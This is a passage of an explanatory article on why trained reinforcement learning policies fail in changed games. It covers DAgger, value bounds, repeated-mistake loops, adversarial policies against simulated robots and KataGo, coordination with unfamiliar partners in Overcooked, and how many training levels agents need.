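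However, $e$ now has to be the error rate in the states that the learner itself reaches, and behaviour cloning does not train on those. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples:

1. Train a first policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Let this policy play, and ask the expert what it would have done in each state the policy visited.
3. Add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and repeat.

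In the racing game Super Tux Kart, behaviour cloning did not improve with more recorded laps, because the human expert's laps were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to get back to the middle of the track. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds of about 1,000 examples each, and after 15 rounds it never did. In Super Mario Bros., DAgger's policies eventually learned to free Mario from obstacles because he had got stuck there in earlier rounds. They covered an average of about 3,000 units on stages 4,200 to 4,300 units long, much further than behaviour cloning did.

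DAgger needs an expert who can answer questions throughout training, which is often expensive or impossible. It also gives no better guarantee in games where a single wrong move is fatal, because $u$ can then be as large as $T$. Reinforcement learning needs no expert, and its agents train on the states their own mistakes lead to. But they learn to recover from the mistakes they make in the training game, and a variant may cause different ones.

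### When the rules change slightly

Errors can also build up when the policy stays the same and the game changes. Suppose the old and new games have the same rewards, between 0 and 1 per step, but different next-state probabilities. Let $e$ now be the largest total variation distance between these probabilities for any state and action. Total variation distance is the largest difference between any event's probabilities in the two games. If $e$ is 0.001, one can think of the new game as behaving like the old one except on at most one move in a thousand, on average.

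Let $V$ be the policy's value in the old game and $V'$ its value in the new one. The immediate rewards cancel, which leaves

$$V(s)-V'(s)=\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[V(s')]\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[V(s')-V'(s')].$$

The first term is the effect of the changed rules on this step. Values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the two averages differ by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. The second term is the difference that remains from the next state onwards. If $D$ is the largest difference in value in any state, then

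$$D\le\frac{\gamma e}{1-\gamma}+\gamma D,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D\le\frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma$ = 0.99 and $e$ = 0.001, the policy's value can change by at most 9.9 out of a possible 100. A discount factor of 0.99 makes the agent look about 100 steps ahead, so this limit is roughly the same $eT^2$ as before.

The size of this loss depends on whether the agent can recover. Suppose an agent earns one point per step, but in the new game it has a 0.001 chance on each step of falling into a pit. If it never gets out, the policy's value drops from 100 to about 91, close to the worst case. If it climbs out after one step without reward, the value drops by only about 0.1.

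A policy that was best in the old game falls short of the best policy in the new game by at most twice the bound, or 19.8 with these numbers. The bound is doubled because the new rules can lower the old policy's value by up to 9.9 and raise another policy's value by up to the same amount.

The bound is of little use when a change affects most moves. If a ball always flies faster, every move leads to a different next state, so $e$ is 1 and the bound is 9,900, well above the possible maximum of 100. When only a few transitions change, as with a moved wall, we can replace $e$ with its average over the states that the policy visits in the new game. If the wall affects one visited state in a thousand, the bound is again 9.9.

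*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) notes that simulators learned from data are only ever approximately correct, and can be badly wrong outside the situations in that data. A small average error on the data therefore does not guarantee a small $e$ in the states a policy reaches.

### Repeating the same mistake

A wrong move can also leave the agent where it was. In *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, Ghosh (2021) describes an agent in an unfamiliar maze that walks into a wall. The image it sees does not change, so if its policy always selects the same action for the same image, the agent will keep walking into the wall forever.

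The paper behind that article, *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* by Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), studies this in a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and chooses one of ten labels. The episode ends when it guesses correctly. After a wrong guess, it loses a point and tries again with the same picture, up to 20 guesses in total. Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures. On new pictures, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label.

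Suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time, and the other nine labels are equally likely when it is wrong. Three ways of continuing then give these results:

| After a wrong first guess | Episodes finished within 20 guesses | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same label | 80% | −4.0 |
| Choose at random from all ten labels | 97% | −1.8 |
| Rule out each failed label | 100% | −1.0 |

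Without the limit of 20, the agent that repeats itself would never finish the other 20% of episodes. In the experiment, agents using these three strategies performed equally well on the training pictures, but the one that repeated itself did worst on new ones. During training, an agent has little reason to learn what to do after a wrong guess, because it can learn to label every training picture correctly on the first try.

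Ghosh and colleagues explain this with what they call the epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a partially observed Markov decision process, in which the agent cannot see everything that matters, and "epistemic" refers to the agent's lack of knowledge. After training on a few levels, many different games are consistent with everything the agent has seen. In the guessing game, each of these games labels the new pictures differently. Each episode of the epistemic POMDP uses one of the consistent games, drawn at random in proportion to how plausible it is given the training data, and the agent does not know which one it is playing. If those plausibilities are right, a policy's average return in this process equals its expected return at test time.

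So an agent can see the whole maze and still be uncertain about the right move, because its training did not determine how to read a new maze. The best policy then generally needs a memory of what it has already tried. Without memory, it may have to act at random. In the guessing game with no limit on guesses, an agent that is 80% sure of one label and has no memory should choose that label only 40% of the time. It will make four wrong guesses on average, but it will always find the right label eventually.

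A strategy can also be worse in every training level and still be the better choice for new ones. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot looking for the otters in a zoo. It can read a map or look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows would work better in new zoos.

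Making the policy act more randomly everywhere is unreliable because random moves also spoil decisions the agent would have made correctly. Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP, is meant to add randomness only where the training levels leave the right action uncertain. It trains four policies on different random selections of those levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy. To build the combined policy, LEEP takes the highest probability that any of the four gives each action, then rescales these probabilities to add up to one. If the four policies prefer different actions, the combined policy will try several of them.

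On new levels of four Procgen games, LEEP clearly beat PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. In a later comparison with 200 training levels, reported in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023), LEEP scored 6.78 against PPO's 5.78 on new Maze levels and 4.42 against 2.54 on new Heist levels. But in the same comparison it often scored lower than PPO on the training levels, with 6.86 against 7.97 in Heist and 1.9 against 12.86 in Miner, a game that Ghosh and colleagues had not included in their main test.

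PPO did especially badly when Ghosh and colleagues reduced the number of Maze training levels to 50. Its score on new levels fell during training until it was worse than that of an agent moving at random, while LEEP avoided this decline. Getting stuck in loops could explain PPO's result, because random moves eventually lead out of a loop. But part of LEEP's advantage came from combining several policies, since a combination of four policies trained without the penalty also beat PPO, though by less than LEEP did. The scores therefore do not show how much of the gain came from escaping repeated mistakes.

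## Why does a new opponent or partner upset a trained policy?

A learner in a two-player game chooses only its own moves, and the next position depends on the other player's moves too. Let $T(s' \mid s,a,b)$ be the probability that state $s$ leads to $s'$ when the learner plays $a$ and the other player plays $b$. If the other player chooses $b$ with probability $\sigma(b \mid s)$, the learner faces the transition rule

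$$P_\sigma(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \sigma(b \mid s)\,T(s' \mid s,a,b).$$

The learner only experiences $P_\sigma$. A new opponent changes $\sigma$, so the learner faces a new environment even though the rules of the game, $T$, are the same. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact to turn a two-player game against a fixed opponent into an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard reinforcement learning can handle. If the other player is also learning, the environment keeps changing during training. Many algorithms are then no longer guaranteed to settle on a good policy, as *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) notes.

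The bound on small rule changes from the previous section applies here almost unchanged. Suppose the new opponent's move probabilities differ from the old one's by at most $e$ in every state, measured by total variation distance. The learner's next-state probabilities then also differ by at most $e$. If rewards depend on the opponent's move too, the policy's value changes by at most $e/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma$ = 0.99 and $e$ = 0.001, that is 10 points out of a possible 100. But two good players often choose different moves in the same position. If both play deterministically and differ in even one state, $e$ is 1 and the bound is useless.

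### A best reply that flips

Rock-paper-scissors shows how a best reply can change abruptly while its value changes only slightly. A win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The table lists frequencies in the order rock, paper, scissors.

| Learner's move | Average score against (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | Against (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) | Against an opponent who always plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
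| Rock | 0 | +0.01 | +1 |
| Paper | +0.01 | −0.01 | −1 |
| Scissors | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The two opponents differ in only one game out of a hundred, but paper is the best reply to the first and rock is the best reply to the second. A policy that always plays paper wins 1 point per 100 games against the first opponent and loses 1 against the second. That difference hardly matters, but the same policy loses all 100 games against an opponent who always plays scissors.

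The decision surface here divides the opponent's possible move frequencies into three regions by best reply, and the regions meet where all three moves are equally common. Near that point, the best reply is only slightly better than the others. The score of a single game has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so after 6,700 games against the first opponent, paper's average score would be only about one standard error above zero. A learner that does settle on paper ends up with the same policy it would have learned against an opponent who only plays rock, so the policy contains no information about how close the choice was.

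### What an equilibrium guarantees

The exploitability of a policy $\pi$ is the amount that the best possible opponent gains against it, beyond what that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma,\pi) - v.$$

Here $u(\sigma,\pi)$ is the opponent's average score when it plays $\sigma$ against $\pi$, and $v$ is its score when both sides play perfectly, which is 0 in rock-paper-scissors. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, the maximum. The player with frequencies (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) has an exploitability of only 0.01, even though always playing paper beats that player on average. So a policy can beat an opponent and still be far easier to exploit than that opponent.

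Two strategies form an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability, meaning that it gets at least the game's value on average against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy plays each move with equal probability. It breaks even on average against everyone, so it doesn't take advantage of weak opponents, such as one who always plays scissors. Lanctot and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in Leduc poker, which uses six cards. A method that approximates an equilibrium by averaging over its past strategies eventually reached lower exploitability than their own methods, which train against mixtures of opponents, but their methods won more against a set of fixed programs.

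With more than two players, this guarantee no longer holds. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player pays one point to each of them. It is an equilibrium for all three to choose at random, and each then averages zero. If two players both switch to always choosing heads, the third, still choosing at random, is the odd one out half the time and loses one point per game on average. At an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but here two players changed together.

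Cooperative games usually have several incompatible equilibria. Two people who meet in a corridor can both keep left or both keep right, and either convention works perfectly. But someone who always keeps left will collide with someone who always keeps right, even though each is following one of these equilibria.

Even in two-player zero-sum games, the guarantee applies only to an exact equilibrium. Idealised versions of self-play provably reach one, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. With neural networks, self-play may never settle, or it may settle where neither copy can improve through small changes, even though a very different opponent could still win. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states, too many for anyone to compute the best opponent, but researchers can train an opponent to beat the policy. Its success gives a lower bound on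 exploitability, because a better opponent may exist.

### Partners from separate training runs

Lanctot and colleagues measured how closely agents fit the partner they trained with. They repeated the training several times, changing only the random seed, and each run produced a player 1 and a player 2. They had every player 1 play 100 episodes with every player 2. If *D* is the average total score of pairs from the same run and *O* is the average for pairs from different runs, the proportional loss is (*D* − *O*)/*D*. They call the underlying effect joint-policy correlation.

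In the laser tag game, two agents move around a grid and see only the area near them. An agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam, which sends the target to a new starting point. In a second game, the agents collect apples, and in a third, they earn a reward when both have reached their destinations.

| Game and map | Trained together (*D*) | Strangers (*O*) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
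| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% |
| Gathering apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Finding a path | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2% |

(For small3, the paper gives a loss of 62.5%, but its own averages work out at 60.7%.)

In laser tag, pairs of agents that had not trained together scored a third to nearly three-quarters less than pairs that had, even though all the agents had trained on the same map, with the same algorithm and for the same time. The loss grew on larger maps, where the agents saw a smaller share of the grid. Each score is the sum of both agents' points, so a lower score means that the pair made fewer tags overall, not that one agent beat the other. The other two games showed almost no loss, presumably because the agents there hardly need to respond to each other.

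Lanctot and colleagues also trained agents against mixtures of policies. On the three laser tag maps, pairing strangers trained this way led to a loss of only about 6% to 15%. Much of the original loss therefore came from training with a single partner rather than from the maps themselves.

### An easier opponent can be harder to beat

A policy can also do worse when the new opponent is objectively weaker. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (Raghu, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a game with a known perfect strategy. An attacker has pieces on a ladder with levels from 0 to *K* and wins by getting one to level *K*. Each turn, the attacker splits the pieces into two sets. The defender destroys one set, and every piece in the other moves up a level.

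A piece on level *i* is worth $2^{-(K-i)}$, so a piece one step from the top is worth one half and a piece two steps away is worth a quarter. The potential is the total value of all the pieces. If it is below 1, the defender can always win by destroying the more valuable set. The surviving set is worth less than one half, and moving up a level doubles its value, so the new total is still below 1. A piece at the top would be worth 1, so no piece can reach the top. If the potential is 1 or more, the attacker can always win. Experimenters can therefore set the difficulty through the starting potential and the number of levels.

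Raghu and colleagues trained defenders at a starting potential of 0.95 against an attacker that always splits the pieces as evenly as possible, which is the best way to attack. They then tested the defenders against an attacker that splits the pieces unevenly, putting only 10% to 40% of the total value in the smaller set. In theory this attacker is easier to beat, but the defenders performed clearly worse against it.

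One possible reason is that the defender has had little practice choosing between unequal sets. If an attacker splits a potential of 0.95 exactly in half, each set is worth 0.475, and the potential returns to 0.95 whichever one the defender destroys. The defender learns almost nothing about comparing sets from these turns. If the attacker instead splits the same pieces into sets worth 0.19 and 0.76, destroying the larger set leaves a potential of 0.38, while destroying the smaller one leaves 1.52, from which a perfect attacker always wins. Some trained networks even valued a set with a single piece below an empty set, so they would have destroyed the empty one. This error was more common in games with more levels.

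Defenders trained alongside a learning attacker did noticeably better against the uneven attacker, although they had never faced it either. A learning attacker probably makes many kinds of split as it improves, which would give the defender more varied training.

The same game shows why counting wrong moves can be misleading. Raghu and colleagues compared their reinforcement learners with networks trained directly on the correct answers. The latter chose the right set more often but won fewer games, because they more often made mistakes that turned a won position into a lost one.

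How badly a policy does against an opponent can also depend on the layout. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) estimated an agent's regret, meaning how far it fell short of the best achievable result, for every combination of 16 random layouts and a population of opponents. The combination with the highest regret did not pair the opponent with the highest average regret and the layout with the highest average regret. So a tester who varies the opponent on one layout, and then the layout with one opponent, may miss the worst case.

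### Opponents trained to find weaknesses

Gleave and colleagues trained opponents to exploit a particular policy, unlike the opponents discussed so far. They used simulated games between two robots. In one, a kicker faces a goalkeeper. In another, two robots wrestle and the one left standing wins. In a third, a runner tries to cross a line while a blocker tries to stop it.

The policies under attack, called victims, had trained through self-play for at least 680 million time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps against one fixed victim. It could see how the victim acted but not the inside of its network. In the running game, the adversary won 86% of the time, while an ordinary blocker won 47%. The adversary fell to the ground in a contorted position instead of standing up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

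Gleave and colleagues then replaced the runner's observations of the blocker's body with a fixed, typical position, so the runner could no longer see what the blocker was doing.

| Blocker | Wins against the ordinary runner | Wins against the runner that cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | About 1% |

Hiding the blocker from the runner makes the runner do worse against an ordinary opponent, but lets it beat the adversary almost every time. The adversary must therefore win by affecting what the runner observes, because its body does nothing else to stop the runner.

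Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain these wins, because most victims could handle strange opponents that had not been trained against them. Robots that moved at random or lay limp were also unlike anything the victims met in training. They won less than 1% of the time in the running and wrestling games, but 30% to 50% in the kicking game. Training an adversary is a search for strange behaviours that lead the victim to wrong decisions, much as a pixel attack is a search for the most damaging pattern of small changes, except that here every observation comes from legal play.

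The attack was less effective in wrestling, where an adversary that lies down loses the match. The adversaries learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle its adversary. Against two other victims, the adversaries won 62% and 45% of matches, less than the best ordinary opponents did. They did even worse when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the adversary then had fewer ways to mislead the victim, because its joint positions supplied 15 of the victim's inputs instead of 24.

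Training the runner further against its adversary reduced the adversary's wins from 87% to about 10%. But when the runner trained against that adversary alone, it lost the ability to play against an ordinary blocker. When it trained against both, ordinary blockers won 57% of the time, up from 48%. In both cases, a newly trained adversary beat the retrained runner at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original. The new adversaries tripped the runner instead of confusing it, so the training may have removed only one kind of weakness.

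### Beating a superhuman Go program

The simulated robots were not especially skilled, and a much stronger policy might have fewer weaknesses. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group by filling the last empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns from self-play and combines its network with a search. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

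Wang and colleagues trained adversaries against the strongest KataGo network of 2022. The adversaries could query the network but not see its weights. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points.

After Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a hand-written rule, a second adversary learned what they call a cyclic attack. The adversary lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the whole group. It won all 1,048 games when the patched program played without search, and 95.7% when the program used 4,096 visits. It also won 72% of games against the unpatched network using 10 million visits. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and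 human experts learned to use it unaided.

The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. No single ranking by strength can describe these results. This matters for self-play, which relies on the assumption that a program that beats its earlier versions is becoming harder for everyone to beat. KataGo rarely if ever met an opponent like this during self-play, because it always played a copy of itself with the same habits.

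Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, starts some self-play games from positions that show the cyclic attack. These games made up 0.08% of self-play from December 2022 and later a few tenths of a percent. The second defence was nine rounds of training in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo.

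| KataGo network | Method of attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Unnecessary gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on more such positions | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, with a small group inside the ring | 65,536 | 42% |
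| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, with a long ring | 512 | 81% |

The third defence used a different type of network, to test whether KataGo's was to blame. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board and so might have trouble recognising a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program of professional strength on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Cyclic attacks beat it too. They consider self-play the most likely cause, because playing only an opponent just like itself may discourage a program from exploring, but they did not test this directly.

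The defences had some effect. After both kinds of extra training, KataGo could beat the attacks it had trained on, and the new attacks won less often when it searched more. These included the adversary with the long ring, which used less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended network. The newest network tested is from May 2024, so the results do not cover KataGo's 2025 and 2026 networks.

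The results of the nine rounds are harder to explain by missing coverage alone. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against an adversary that used a cyclic attack, so KataGo saw many rings. It still lost when the ring had a different size or contained a different group of stones. To a human player, these differences are subtle and make the attack no harder to stop. KataGo apparently did not apply what it learned about one kind of ring to others, so training on more positions of one kind may not protect a policy even against closely related positions.

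### Taking moves away

An adversary may also restrict the policy's own choices. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studies agents trained by self-play that lose some of their legal moves. This change differs from the contexts in the first section, which keep the list of actions fixed. Outside games, a broken motor or a withdrawn software function could also remove actions.

Kujur trained a DQN agent on versions of Leduc poker for 20,000 hands. A second network, the adversary, then learned which move to remove in each situation, while the agent trained for another 10,000 hands under the removals. In the ordinary six-card game, the agent's average result fell from −0.10 to −1.17 chips per hand when moves were removed at random, and to −2.57 when the adversary chose them. In a 40-card version, it fell from −0.09 to −0.63 with random removal and to −3.00 with the adversary. Even when random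 removal affected as many situations as the adversary did, about 65 in the six-card game, the agent lost 1.03 chips per hand, compared with 2.32 against the adversary.

The loss from removing one move is roughly the probability of reaching that situation times the difference in value between the best move and the one the agent has to play instead. The identity in the first section adds up losses in the same way, and it also explains why always removing the same move can be harmless. In a small chase game on a grid, an agent that could never move up scored 0.71, compared with 0.70 with all its moves, because it found other routes. Removing moves at random reduced its score to 0.04, and an adversary that chose which move to remove in each position reduced it to −0.58.

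These results are weaker evidence of brittleness than the Go attacks, because even a perfect player would score less after losing its best move. The agents also trained under the removals, and Kujur reports that further training brought no recovery, which suggests that much of the damage came from the missing moves themselves. Comparing the agents with the best possible play under the same removals would separate this effect from brittleness. The results also come from a single-author preprint on small games.

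### Unfamiliar partners in a kitchen

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues adapted the video game *Overcooked* to study how well a trained agent cooperates with people. In their version, two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points for every dish they deliver. They have to fetch onions, fill pots, collect plates and stay out of each other's way.

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) describe people playing with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released. Even in the simplest kitchen, where either cook can do every job alone, the agents sometimes stopped making progress if the person did something unusual, such as leaving plates on several counters. They stood in a corner, or repeatedly picked up an onion and put it down. This happened with agents trained through self-play, agents trained in a population of partners, and agents trained to take human behaviour into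 account. Their behaviour resembles that of the agent in the previous section that kept walking into a wall, though these are observations rather than measurements.

Such failures have two main explanations. The partner's habits may lead to states that the agent never visited in training, so it plays badly there even though playing well would require no agreement with the partner. Or the two may follow incompatible conventions, like the people in the corridor, so the pair fails although each plays sensibly.

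Gessler and colleagues illustrate the first explanation with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has two bulbs, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered, and the pet determines which lights up. Bob sees the lit bulb and guesses the pet. He can always guess correctly by checking whether the bulb's number is odd or even, whichever button Alice pressed. Bobs trained in self-play learned only the bulbs their own Alice used, so they failed with other Alices. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with every partner. The self-play Bobs failed because they had seen too few of the bulbs in training, not because they depended on a private code, as it had appeared.

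To test the same idea in the kitchens, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by self-play and measured how well each scored with a copy of itself and with the others. In a second version, they had all the agents play in pairs, saved every tenth state, and then started self-play games from those states. They repeated this ten times during training. The agents practised in states that strangers would create but never trained with a stranger, so they could not agree on a convention with one. The last two columns below give the proportional loss with strangers, calculated as for laser tag.

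| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with itself / with strangers | With added starting states: with itself / with strangers | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 | 1% | 2% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 277 / 276 | 0% | 0% |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 | 55% | 26% |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 | 31% | 4% |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 | 64% | 24% |

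Gessler and colleagues conclude that the failures came mostly from poor state coverage. The Forced Coordination results support this, since the gap between the two scores almost closed. The gap shrank from 118 to 71 points in Coordination Ring and from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit, so coverage accounts for only part of the gap there, at least with this amount of practice.

The extra starting states came from games among the same ten agents that were later tested together. This makes the experiment useful for finding the cause of the failures, but the scores may overestimate how well these agents would work with people or another laboratory's agents. The agents might also learn something about conventions from the added states. According to Gessler and colleagues, Coordination Ring probably has two equally good strategies, and a state from the middle of a game can show which one the pair was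 following. An agent that practises from such states may learn to continue either strategy, which would improve its coordination as well as its coverage of states.

Agents trained with a population of partners usually learn one way of playing that suits the whole population reasonably well. Lou, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *PECAN* that this serves an unfamiliar partner poorly. Their agent trains with randomly weighted mixtures of other policies and uses past games to judge whether its partner is a weak, middling or strong player. Paired with a program that imitates human players, it beat the methods they compared it with in all five kitchens. Its score fell when they removed either the mixtures or the judgement of skill. The mixtures widen the range of partners seen in training, but the benefit from judging skill suggests that adapting to the partner also helps.

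In the original kitchens, both cooks can see everything, so they never need to tell each other anything. Gessler and colleagues therefore built new ones in which the required recipe changes and each cook sees only nearby squares. In some, only one cook can see the recipe and has to communicate it to the other. Scores can be negative because the cooks may lose points for delivering the wrong dish.

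| New kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with itself / with strangers | With added starting states: with itself / with strangers |
|---|---|---|
| A button can reveal the recipe, simple layout | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 |
| A button can reveal the recipe, ring layout | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 |
| The pair must agree on signals during the game, simple layout | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 |
| The pair must agree on signals during the game, wide layout | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 |
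| One cook can demonstrate the recipe, simple layout | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 |

Wider coverage substantially raised the score with strangers only in the last of these kitchens, where a cook can infer something about the recipe from the first ingredient its partner puts in the pot. In the others, agents trained by self-play had invented private signals, such as placing a particular ingredient on the middle counter. With a stranger, they stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. In some kitchens, the pair must agree on signals during the game. Gessler and colleagues designed these so that no fixed convention would work with strangers. The cooks have to work out what a signal means from whether a delivery succeeds. They cannot learn its meaning in training because the next partner may use the same signal for a different recipe.

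## Why not train on every version of the game?

Training on every variant of a game could prevent failures on unfamiliar ones, but there are often too many variants to cover. Suppose a game has ten environment variables, such as the speed of the ball, the position of a wall and the colour of the background. If each can take five values, the game has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 variants. If training a separate policy for each one takes an hour on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that trains most neural networks, training them all takes about 1,100 GPU-years. An eleventh variable, also with five possible values, would multiply that total by five.

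The number of versions grows even faster when opponents can vary too. If an opponent has three moves to choose from in each of 20 situations, and always makes the same move in the same situation, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, ways it could play.

In practice, one policy can train on a sample of variants and then play others, so the amount of training needed depends on how quickly performance on unseen variants improves as the sample grows. The calculation above instead gives each variant its own policy and assumes that nothing learned in one variant helps in another.

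### How many levels agents needed

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured this in CoinRun, the platform game in which the agent runs right to collect a coin. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply of levels. Every agent trained for 256 million steps and then played new levels from the same generator. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs.

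| Training levels | Small network: training levels / new levels | Larger network: training levels / new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 99.4 / 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 / 70.5 | 99.2 / 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 / 75.6 | 97.8 / 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 98.1 / 98.3 |

The number of levels an agent needs depends on the network as well as on the game. With 100 training levels, the small network and the larger one both had a generalisation gap (performance on training levels minus performance on new ones) of about 33 percentage points. With 4,000 levels, the gap was 2 points for the larger network and still 12 for the small one. The larger network did better on new levels after training on 2,000 levels than the small network with an unlimited supply.

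Using more levels took almost no extra computation here, because a program generates them and all the agents trained for the same number of steps. The agent with unlimited levels played about 2 million of them and rarely repeated one. At that rate, an agent with 100 levels would have played each one about 20,000 times.

Other games needed more training levels. In a maze game where the agent sees only the squares around it, the larger network (with a memory added) solved 68% of new mazes after training on 1,000 mazes and 87% after 16,000. The gap between its performance on training mazes and on new ones closed only at about 128,000 training mazes, when the agent solved 99%.

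An agent that scores as well on new levels as on its training levels may still play both badly. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins scattered over each level, agents trained on 6,400 levels scored 11.7 on those levels and 11.4 on new ones. Agents trained on unlimited levels scored about 15.9 on both, but they were still learning after 2 billion steps. Their scores levelled off at about 20 only after some 6 billion steps, so in this game the length of training was a bigger obstacle than the number of levels.

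Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the measurement on all 16 Procgen games, with 100 to 100,000 training levels. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. Each run of 200 million steps took about 24 GPU-hours, so testing one training-set size on all 16 games, with four runs per game, took 16 × 4 × 24 = 1,536 GPU-hours. The researchers considered this too much computation to do regularly and recommended that others train on 500 levels, near the point where agents begin to generalise.

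These curves are about seven and eight years old. Larger networks did better on new levels in both studies, so a current network might need fewer training levels. But the curves only show performance on new levels from the same generator. The ordinary CoinRun generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end, so even unlimited levels from it would not have taught Langosco and colleagues' agents to look for the coin elsewhere.

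### Variants that rarely appear

A generator may also produce some variants so seldom that training misses them. Let $p$ be the probability that a random draw gives a particular variant. The chance that $n$ draws all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn},$$

which falls to 5% when $pn = \ln 20 \approx 3$. It therefore takes about $3/p$ draws to have a 95% chance of meeting the variant at least once.

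| Probability of the variant | Draws for a 95% chance of meeting it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | About 150 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |
| 1 in 9,765,625 (one combination in the ten-variable game) | About 29 million |

The CoinRun agent trained on unlimited levels used about 128 steps per level. At that rate, 29 million draws would take 3.7 billion steps, nearly 15 times as many as the agent's training took.

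Training on a variant once is also not nearly enough to learn to play it, because one episode among millions barely changes the network. The problem wouldn't be visible in the average score either. If a policy always fails on a variant that makes up one level in a thousand, its average drops by only 0.1 percentage points, less than the usual difference between two CoinRun runs with the same settings.

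By the same formula, a tester must run a policy on about 3,000 random variants without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than one variant in a thousand.

All of this depends on $p$, which the designer of the generator can change. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of training levels, so an agent would probably meet this previously absent variant within 150 levels. But a designer can only raise $p$ for variants that somebody has thought of.

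### When similar games are still expensive to learn

The CoinRun and Procgen curves come from particular games. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, studied the worst case mathematically and found that learning can be extremely expensive even when the variants are very similar. Their result holds under assumptions that mostly favour the learner:

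- All variants share the same states and actions, a game lasts $H$ steps, and the total reward is at most 1.
- Each action leads to the same next state in every variant. Only the rewards differ, by an amount proportional to $1/H$ per step.
- One policy is the best possible in every variant when play begins from the usual start.
- A known method quickly finds the best policy for any single variant.
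- Drawing a new variant is free. The learner can try any action in any state it likes, and each try counts as one query.

Malik and colleagues constructed a family of variants that satisfies all these conditions but still requires a number of queries on the order of

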